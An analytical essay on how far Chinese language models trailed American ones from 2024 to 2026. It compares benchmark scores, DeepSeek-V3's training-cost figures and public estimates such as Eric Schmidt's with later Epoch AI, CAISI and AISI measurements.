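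The comparison with Google is less convincing. Google had invented the transformer, designed its own AI chips and could buy as many others as it could afford. China had talented researchers too, but it could not legally buy the best chips, and its government could not have quickly changed that by deciding to try harder.

The trends that advocates could cite in the summer of 2024 pointed in different directions. China had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 but only 14 months to match GPT-4, and its scores on the main tests were getting closer to American ones. But its disadvantage in training compute was growing by about 65% a year. Anyone who expected China to catch up had to explain why its models would keep gaining despite this. Aschenbrenner tried to, forecasting that China would make its own chips and steal American methods. Only Wang named a level at which the trend should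 cause alarm, which was a ratio of three Nvidia chips to one from Huawei. If Nvidia was making four million chips a year, as he said, and Huawei made 200,000 in 2024, the ratio that year was 20 to one.

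## September 2024 to January 2025: reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and revised estimates

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. Chinese models had almost caught up with GPT-4o on several standard tests, but o1-preview was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science, so the American lead looked large again.

### Why o1 seemed to reopen the lead

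o1 could work through a problem at length, breaking it into steps, correcting its mistakes and changing its approach. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to good answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

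The table gives scores in per cent for the models discussed here, as their developers published them.

| Model | Published | AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.3 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| o1-preview | 12 September | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 (scores only) | 12 September | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September | 23.3 | 83.1 | 49.0 |
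| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November | 52.5 | 91.6 | below o1-preview |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November | 50.0 | 90.6 | 65.2 |

GPT-4o scored less than two points above Qwen2.5-72B on GPQA Diamond and well below it on AIME. o1-preview beat the Qwen model by 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 21 on AIME. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* placed o1 "head and shoulders above every other LLM on the market today".

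OpenAI also made o1 harder to copy by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It cited competitive advantage as one reason. A competitor could have trained its own model on the full reasoning.

### DeepSeek's reply after ten weeks

On 20 November DeepSeek put a reasoning model called R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. DeepSeek (2024) announced "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model scored higher than o1-preview on both and slightly higher on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It scored lower on GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench's programming problems and a set of logic puzzles.

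DeepSeek did not release the model's weights that day, and The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reported that DeepSeek had given no date for doing so. Maginative pointed out that the company had also not published a model card, detailed benchmark results or a description of how it had trained the model. Outsiders therefore could not tell how large the model was or what it had cost.

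They could test it, though, because DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day and showed the model's full reasoning. In the discussion under *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a post from the day of the release, one user reported that the model was exactly level with o1-preview on school competition mathematics but noticeably worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. Although this was one person's informal test, it fits DeepSeek's own results, which were best in mathematics.

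DeepSeek does not seem to have chosen its comparison figures to make OpenAI look bad, since in two cases it used the higher figure for OpenAI's model. It gave o1-preview a Codeforces rating of 1,428, against 1,450 for its own model, while OpenAI's figure for o1-preview was 1,258. It also gave GPT-4o 76.6% on MATH, a score from the model's launch in May, although OpenAI's September table gave 60.3%.

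A larger problem with comparing reasoning models is that their scores depend on how much computing they use. R1-Lite-Preview solved 21% of AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. o1-preview's score rose from 44.6% to 56.7% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Extra computing could therefore change a score by more than R1-Lite-Preview's eight-point lead over o1-preview on AIME, which is about one question on a 15-question paper.

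### Alibaba's QwQ

On 28 November Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It scored slightly higher than o1-preview on AIME and MATH but eight points lower on GPQA Diamond. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba published the weights immediately, and Qwen's *QwQ* (2024) included code for running the model. Anyone with suitable hardware could therefore repeat the tests or try their own questions.

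Two Chinese companies had thus matched o1-preview in competition mathematics within 11 weeks, whereas China had needed 14 months to match GPT-4. Patel and colleagues later explained that the method was new and still offered large gains for little compute. A developer could start with a finished model and train it further on reasoning, without paying for a much larger training run. The group expected later reasoning models to take longer to match, as developers used up the easy improvements.

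Neither Chinese model came close to the 74.4% on AIME that OpenAI had published for the full o1 in September. OpenAI did not release that model until December, so comparing release dates understates the company's lead.

### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Earlier in November Tencent had released Hunyuan-Large, an ordinary open-weight model. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. These included almost 1.5 trillion generated by other models, which Tencent used mainly to improve Hunyuan-Large's mathematics, programming and specialist knowledge.

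The usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token puts the model's training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But *Hunyuan-Large* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2024) calculates that the model needed about 9.6 operations because of its attention step and use of experts. That raises the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Tencent compared Hunyuan-Large with other open-weight models but not with GPT-4o, Claude or o1-preview. The chat version beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU (89.9% to 87.3%) and MATH (77.4% to 73.8%). But it scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, almost nine points below the Llama model and 31 below o1-preview. The base version was also ahead on MMLU but slightly behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. Hunyuan-Large was a strong open model by that summer's standards, but its results did little to show that China had caught up with the best American models.

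### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3, also as an open-weight model, on 26 December. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek kept the latent attention and small experts of V2, and trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is about three times the figure for V2, but less than half the figure for Qwen2.5-72B and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The scores below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024).

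| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o (May) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (a sample of MATH) | 90.2 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 51.6 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 23.8 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

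V3 beat the May version of GPT-4o on all six tests, seven and a half months after that model's release. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics and programming contests but trailed it in science, general knowledge and software repair. V3 did well in mathematics partly because DeepSeek had trained it to imitate the way R1, a reasoning model the company was still developing, checked its own work.

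DeepSeek also introduced several ways of saving money with V3. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is about twice as fast as using 16-bit ones, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek was the first to report that the method worked on a model of this size, although Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had used it for some time.

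DeepSeek again used H800s, and avoided most of the delay from their slow links by having the chips exchange data while they calculated.

DeepSeek also changed how it spread work evenly among the experts. In V2 it had penalised uneven use during training, but too strong a penalty makes a model worse. In V3 each expert instead has a small positive or negative adjustment that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, DeepSeek's software lowers the adjustment for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

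### How DeepSeek calculated $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. It estimated the cost by multiplying the total chip-hours by $2, the assumed hourly rental price of an H800.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training on conversations and reasoning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
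| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

Nobody outside DeepSeek could check the hours directly, but they are consistent with the published size of the model. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip hours requires about 343 trillion operations per second from each chip. That is 35% of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, a normal rate for a large training run, and about 17% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek therefore did not need extraordinary engineering to train V3 in the time it reported. With 2,048 chips, the main training would have taken 54 days.

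The figure leaves out most of what it cost DeepSeek to be able to build V3:

- **Research.** The technical report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs. That covers the months of work on latent attention.
- **Failed runs.** DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back and repeat part of V3's training, but the total does not include unsuccessful experiments before it.
- **R1.** V3 learned from R1's reasoning, and the 5,000 hours of final training are far too few to include R1's own development.
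- **Staff.** Patel and colleagues put the number of employees at about 150, and had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. Five such salaries would exceed the whole $5.6 million.
- **The chips.** At $20,000 to $25,000 each, the price that Aschenbrenner gave for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $41 million to $51 million before servers and networking.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers, including those it shared with its parent company, had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They called the widely repeated figure of $6 million for the model's cost "wrong". DeepSeek had never presented the figure that way; its report lists the excluded costs immediately after the total.

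American figures for training costs are often just as narrow, so the fairest comparison is between single training runs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars. V3 was therefore several times cheaper to train than a model of broadly similar ability, but not hundreds of times cheaper. Part of the saving came from training V3 later. If methods become four times as efficient each year, a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same level after six months.

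### Eric Schmidt's change of mind

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few race advocates who gave a figure for the American lead and later said publicly that he had been wrong. He chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank focused on American competition with China, and has invested in AI companies.

| Date | Source | What Schmidt said about China |
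|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Harvard Gazette | "A couple years behind" |
| 7 May 2024 | Bloomberg interview | Behind by "two or three years probably" |
| 18 November 2024 | The Harvard Crimson | The US is falling behind (the newspaper's paraphrase) |
| 24 November 2024 | CNN | "Very close" |
| Late 2024 | SCSP podcast | "Six months behind", but also "caught up" |
| 13 December 2024 | PBS | "Very close to our top models" |

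Despite his first estimate, Schmidt was not confident. Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* reports that he told an audience at Harvard that Chinese companies lacked advanced chips and enough text in Chinese, but that "they're going to win". By the following May he was more optimistic. Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024), in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, quote him as saying that two or three years "in my world is an eternity". According to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*, he named the shortage of chips as China's biggest obstacle and called the United States "the likely winner if we don't screw it up". He made these remarks the day after DeepSeek released V2.

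In November Eric Schmidt told Bloomberg that in the past few weeks China had brought out models that were "rivals of the best American ones, which I never thought would be possible". CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* records him naming Qwen and "Hongyong", almost certainly Hunyuan. On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024) he said that the two-year advantage he had once described on the programme "looks like it's over". He added that three Chinese models had come out in a month, but did not name them.

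Schmidt explained his earlier estimate in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), saying that a visit to China with Henry Kissinger in mid-2023 had convinced him the country was about two years behind. His May 2024 estimate may still have relied on that trip, because it does not fit the Chinese models then available. Like Jenny Xiao's similar estimate in February, it overstated the gap, since Yi-34B had nearly matched GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023. Much of the change in his estimate between May and November therefore reflected what he had learned rather than new progress by Chinese companies.

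The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, published the strongest version of his new view. It reported that he had told a forum on 18 November that the United States was falling behind China, and it referred to China's "newfound lead", but it did not quote him saying either. It quoted him as saying that Americans had "screwed up" and that limits on hardware had "worked for a while". It also reported him as saying that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building their own powerful chips, but the words it quoted, that they had managed "to assemble enough chips to pull it off", could equally mean buying them.

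Judging by his other statements that winter, he probably did not think China was ahead. Six days later on CNN he called the Chinese "very close", and on PBS he said they were "not only catching up, but they will catch up". In SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, the only interview in which he gave a new figure, he said China had gone from two years behind to six months behind in one year. Moments later he said "they've caught up".

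A gap of six months fits the evidence better. It agrees with Kai-Fu Lee's estimate of six to nine months and with the seven and a half months between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Schmidt had told the Harvard forum that even a lead of "a few months" in AGI could grow into a large advantage, so by his own reasoning a country six months behind has not caught up.

Hunyuan was a weak example for Schmidt to choose, given its low score on GPQA Diamond. On the SCSP podcast he used a better one, DeepSeek, and noted that it had built its models without relying on Llama. He had also learned that a company he was funding used Chinese models because they were better than American ones.

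His advice on regulation hardly changed when his estimate did. In May, when he thought China was years behind, he warned against regulating too early. By December he thought China was close, but he still told PBS that the United States should let companies innovate "as quickly as we can" and deal with harms such as loss of privacy if they occurred. He did become more urgent, telling the SCSP audience that the country was "now in a race" for AGI and that winning was crucial.

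### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November, the day after Schmidt's Harvard appearance, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. The commission advises Congress on relations with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the program national priority.

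The original Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb, but the commission's recommendation for an AGI equivalent does not describe a comparable programme in China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. This judgement is about important new technologies in general, so it neither estimates China's lag in language models nor provides evidence of a government project to build AGI.

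The public evidence about Chinese AI in late 2024 pointed mainly to competing companies. Alibaba and Tencent were large commercial businesses, and DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund. The Chinese government could have been running a secret project alongside them, but R1-Lite-Preview, QwQ and V3 could all be explained without one.

The commission's case could still make sense to someone who believed, as Schmidt did, that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. On that view, the United States should hurry even if China has not started. But a large American programme could persuade China to start one. The proposal was still under discussion the following February, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

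### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the full R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1's licence allowed anyone to use the weights commercially and to train new models on its answers. The release came four months after OpenAI published o1's scores and about six weeks after it released the full o1. Patel and colleagues judged R1's reasoning comparable to o1's, though they found it worse in many cases and noted that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much compute it had used. By then OpenAI had also published results for o3, a newer model considerably more capable than R1 or o1.

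## How the 2024 claims compare with later measurements

Epoch AI has since scored most of the important models of 2023 to 2025 on one scale, so the estimates made in 2024 can now be compared with the models that existed at the time. By Epoch AI's count, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

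### How Epoch AI scores a model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. In the usual form of the method:

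**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. No model needs a score on every benchmark. If GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both have scores on one benchmark, and V2 and DeepSeek-R1 both have scores on another, the index can still place GPT-4 and R1 on the same scale.

The index combines all of a model's skills into one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at finding software flaws gets a middling score.

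In Epoch's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Both scores are round and have no margin of error, apparently because Epoch uses these two models to set the scale. American developers took about 14 months to gain those 20 points, or about three weeks per point.

### The Chinese releases of 2024

The table pairs four Chinese models with American ones of about the same score. Like Epoch, it treats scores within one point as equal.

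| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American model | Released | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 2 November 2023 | 117.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 November 2022 | 116.6 | 11 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6 May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.5 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.5 | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | 3.5 months |

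Between V2 and Qwen2.5, the best Chinese score rose by less than four points, but the lag fell from 14 months to four, mainly because American models had improved slowly after GPT-4. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored only 2.7 points higher, so each point in that period corresponded to about five months of American progress.

This also makes it uncertain when China caught up with GPT-4. V2 scored 0.2 points lower than GPT-4 and counts as a match only because of the one-point allowance. Yi-Large, which came out a week after V2, has no score. The first Chinese model in the table to score higher than GPT-4 was Qwen2.5-72B, which came out 18 months after GPT-4.

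DeepSeek-V3 matched o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released alongside o1-preview. By then OpenAI had also released the full o1, which scored 142.3, almost six points higher. DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap to three points in January 2025. An updated R1 came within a point of o1 on 28 May 2025, nearly six months after o1 was released.

### How dates and margins of error change the lag

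Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, the highest of any American model in the summer of 2024. Epoch's table gives 15 February 2024 as its publication date, but the two versions that Epoch tested came out on 24 May and 24 September. The choice of date changes two of the lags:

| Date used for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lag of Qwen2.5-72B | Lag of the first Chinese model at Gemini's level (DeepSeek-V3) |
|---|---|---|
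| 15 February 2024 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 24 May 2024 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 24 September 2024 | 4 months | 3.5 months, counted from o1-mini |

The May date seems the fairest, because the score is not for the February version. Using publication dates throughout would also misdate the score of Alibaba's Qwen Plus, which is well above GPT-4's. The model's publication date is 6 February 2024, but the versions that earned that score came out in 2025.

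V3 has a similar problem, because Epoch gives a single score of 136.5 to the December 2024 version and a March 2025 update. That score is probably too high for the December model. By the developers' figures, the December model was 14 points behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, although Epoch's index ranks V3 slightly above o1-preview overall. If the December version scored about three points lower on the index, the newest leading American model it had matched would be Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the lag would be seven months instead of three and a half.

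The margins of error are also wide. Qwen2.5-72B's true score could be anywhere from 122.1 to 131.4. A score of 122.1 would mean China had still not matched GPT-4 after 18 months, while 131.4 would mean it had passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet after three. The real uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller, because many of the models were scored on the same tests and their scores share some errors. Still, a difference of two or three months between an estimate and the index means little.

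The index's range for V3 ends at 138.3 and its range for o1 starts at 140.0, so China had not caught up with the American frontier by the end of 2024.

### Scoring the estimates

Someone who says that China is two years behind could mean either what scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap or what it calls the forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model has matched. The forward-looking gap is the time from the release of the best American model of the day until a Chinese model matches it. Nobody could know the forward-looking gap at the time, but it can now be measured from later releases.

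The table uses the May date for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Who | Date | Estimate | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | 2 December 2023 | A couple of years | 12 months | 14 months |
| Jenny Xiao | 21 February 2024 | Two to three years | 15 months | 14 months |
| Joe Tsai | 3 April 2024 | Two years | 16 months | 7 months |
| Eric Schmidt | 7 May 2024 | Two to three years | 14 months | 5 months |
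| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 4 June 2024 | Over a year, at GPT-4's level | 15 months | 7 months |
| Alexandr Wang | 12 June 2024 | Roughly level | 15 months | 7 months |
| Kai-Fu Lee | September 2024 | Six to nine months | 18 months, then 4 after Qwen2.5 | 7 months, then 3.5 after o1-mini |
| Eric Schmidt | Late 2024 | Six months | 6 to 7 months | 3.5 months, then 6 after o1 |

Every estimate of two years or more was too long on both counts, even allowing for the margins of error. V3's lowest plausible score is higher than GPT-4's highest, so China had matched GPT-4 by December 2024 at the latest, about 21 months after GPT-4's release. Schmidt's May 2024 estimate was the furthest off. Qwen2.5-72B matched the best American model at the time, the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, in five months.

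Toner, Xiao and Ding estimated in June 2023 that China was at least two or three years behind. Their estimate is harder to check because Epoch's data hardly cover Chinese models from before that date, but it implied that China would not match GPT-4 before March 2025, which was also wrong.

In May 2026, Anthropic's policy essay *2028* argued that tighter controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Raimondo had said in 2023 that the United States already had a lead of about that length.

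Lee's estimates were the most accurate, along with Schmidt's after he changed his mind. Lee's range includes the seven months China took to match Gemini 1.5 Pro, but China matched GPT-4o in four months and o1-mini in three and a half, both below his range. His later claim that Yi-Lightning was five months behind cannot be checked directly because Epoch has no score for that model, but Qwen2.5-72B was four months behind the same American model. Schmidt's estimate of "six months" was accurate, although his claim in the same interview that China had "caught up" was wrong.

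Wang was wrong if he meant time, but he had a better case if he meant scores. V2 was only three points behind GPT-4o, well within the margins of error, though it was almost seven points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Aschenbrenner was correct that the gap at GPT-4's level was over a year. He also said the best Chinese models were at most as good as those from America's second-tier laboratories. When he wrote, V2 scored less than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but more than Meta's Llama 3-70B, which scored 119.3. If Meta belonged to the second tier, he slightly underrated China. By the end of the year his description was no longer accurate, as V3 scored six points more than Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI, and nearly nine more than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

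In May 2024 Zhao Hejuan warned that the release of GPT-5 might put China as much as ten years behind, and Lee said Chinese companies would then be "steps behind". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In Epoch AI's updated table, several Chinese models, including GLM-5.1 from Zhipu (now Z.ai), reached its level around April 2026, about eight months later. Lee was therefore right, and Zhao was far too pessimistic.

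### Aschenbrenner's forecasts on chips, power and theft

Aschenbrenner thought China had a good chance of mass-producing AI chips within a few years. Two and a half years later, China is far from matching American supply. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that China cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress Chinese weakness, but Chinese executives describe the same shortage.

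Wang's warning level was three Nvidia chips for every one from Huawei. The 4% share in the same figures is a ratio of 25 to one. Wang counted chips rather than computing power, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but the gap is still far wider than his warning level.

Aschenbrenner's premise about electricity has held up, since Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths. But the shortage of chips has kept China from benefiting much from that energy.

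His warning about theft is the hardest to judge. He thought American laboratories might leak their key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Anthropic would have good reason to publicise such a theft, but its essay does not mention stolen model weights. It attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the chip controls and the mass collection of American models' answers. The omission is only weak evidence that no theft took place, because a successful theft could remain secret.

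### Claims that gave nothing to score

Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen, Anjney Midha and Dario Amodei did not specify a lag, a capability level or a date, so no measurement could have proved them wrong. Mark Zuckerberg gave a US lead of six to eight months as a goal, and it turned out to be close to Epoch's measured average of seven months. The congressional commission that called the United States and China neck and neck was discussing important technologies in general, not AI alone.

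Andreessen Horowitz's claim that China was "rapidly catching up" was right about the direction, since the lag was shorter after August 2024 than it had been in May. ITIF's forecast that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up had no deadline, so later measurements cannot disprove it.

### What other measurements found

In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, estimated the Chinese lag at about eight months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical method resembles Epoch's, but treats each task as a separate exam question and gives the five fields equal weight. V4 performed at the same level as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

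DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The main difference was the choice of tests. V4 was close to GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, in mathematics. On three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, it was far behind:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, questions not public) | 46% | 79% |
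| PortBench (translating software between languages, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

A reader might also suspect CAISI's choice of tests, since its job includes helping to secure American leadership in AI, but it committed to them before it saw the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an outside comparison based on 17 benchmarks, also supports the distinction between public and private tests. It put open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

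Epoch AI's newer analysis gives a shorter lag than CAISI's. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Part of the difference may come from whether the lag is counted from when American models first came close to a given score or from when they clearly passed it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. More than eight months earlier, GPT-5 had reached 150, but American models had clearly passed K2.6's level only five months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's four-month average is closer to the second figure.

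The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered the second comparison weaker because it used only a few simulated networks.

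Raschka (2026) calculated a shorter gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, he found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. His figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China was ahead in open-weight models.

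Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of test can matter. scaling01 calculated that it was about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but four to five months behind on an estimated ECI score. At the time, short programming problems and tasks for AI agents made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

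The gap was wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks. The institutes called these results preliminary because they had run only a few tests.

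The measured gap for 2024 also depends on the choice of index. On Artificial Analysis's scale, DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus 9.8 months later, the widest gap for any open model on that scale, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, less than a month after V3, and on Epoch's index V3 was only three and a half months behind. One likely reason for the difference is that an index built around the agent tasks of 2026 gives little weight to mathematics, where V3 excelled. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* tries to avoid this problem by dividing the years into eras and judging early models on benchmarks from their own time.

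Even the 9.8-month figure is far below two years. If that figure is correct, Lee's estimate of six to nine months was slightly too optimistic about China rather than slightly too pessimistic.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

These measurements, too, cover only released models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap might really be growing because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

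The Chinese lag behind OpenAI's o3 depends on whether it is counted from the model's first published results or from its release. OpenAI published the first results on 20 December 2024 but did not release o3 until 16 April 2025. In Epoch's updated table, the first Chinese model to come within a point of o3 was DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1 December 2025, and the first to beat it was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. The lag was therefore seven and a half to nine months from o3's release, or 11 to 13 months from the first results, assuming that OpenAI's early version was as good as the one it released.

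Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. The general public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June. In July, scaling01 projected that China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after the April date and over 12 months after the February one. The actual lag may be shorter. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points in October, two more than the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

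Hidden models lengthen America's true lead, which weakens the argument race advocates made in 2024 that China was about to overtake it. But they also mean that an executive who said America was well ahead may have known something that public benchmarks could not show.

### Learning from American models

Chinese developers may also stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

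DeepSeek's own models show how well distillation can work. When the company trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on R1's answers, the smaller model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on GPQA, compared with 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA. Distilling R1 can take as little as 4 billion tokens of answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

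Epoch AI concluded from patchy evidence that distillation can probably reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use, which would fit the difference between results on public and private tests. The Decoder suggests in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. Even with distillation, a reasoning model usually still has to learn from its own trial and error.

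Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that the company attributed K3's improvement to its own changes in model design. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. That later improvement is fair evidence that Chinese models do not depend on distillation alone, though Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier.

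The measured lag is still accurate if Chinese developers used distillation, since a model that passes a test has the ability whatever its source. But the lag would then depend on what American companies release. A Chinese developer that learns from American models would slow down if those models stopped improving or became unavailable. Toner, Xiao and Ding made a similar argument about published research in 2023. The developer would also have trouble overtaking American companies, because distillation requires an existing model to learn from.

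### The gap in compute

Chinese models have stayed several months behind American ones even though Chinese developers have far less computing power. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He said Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers, while OpenAI and others could put huge amounts into research on the next generation of models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

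R1 nevertheless came close to o1 within weeks of o1's full release. It took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch's very rough guess for o1.

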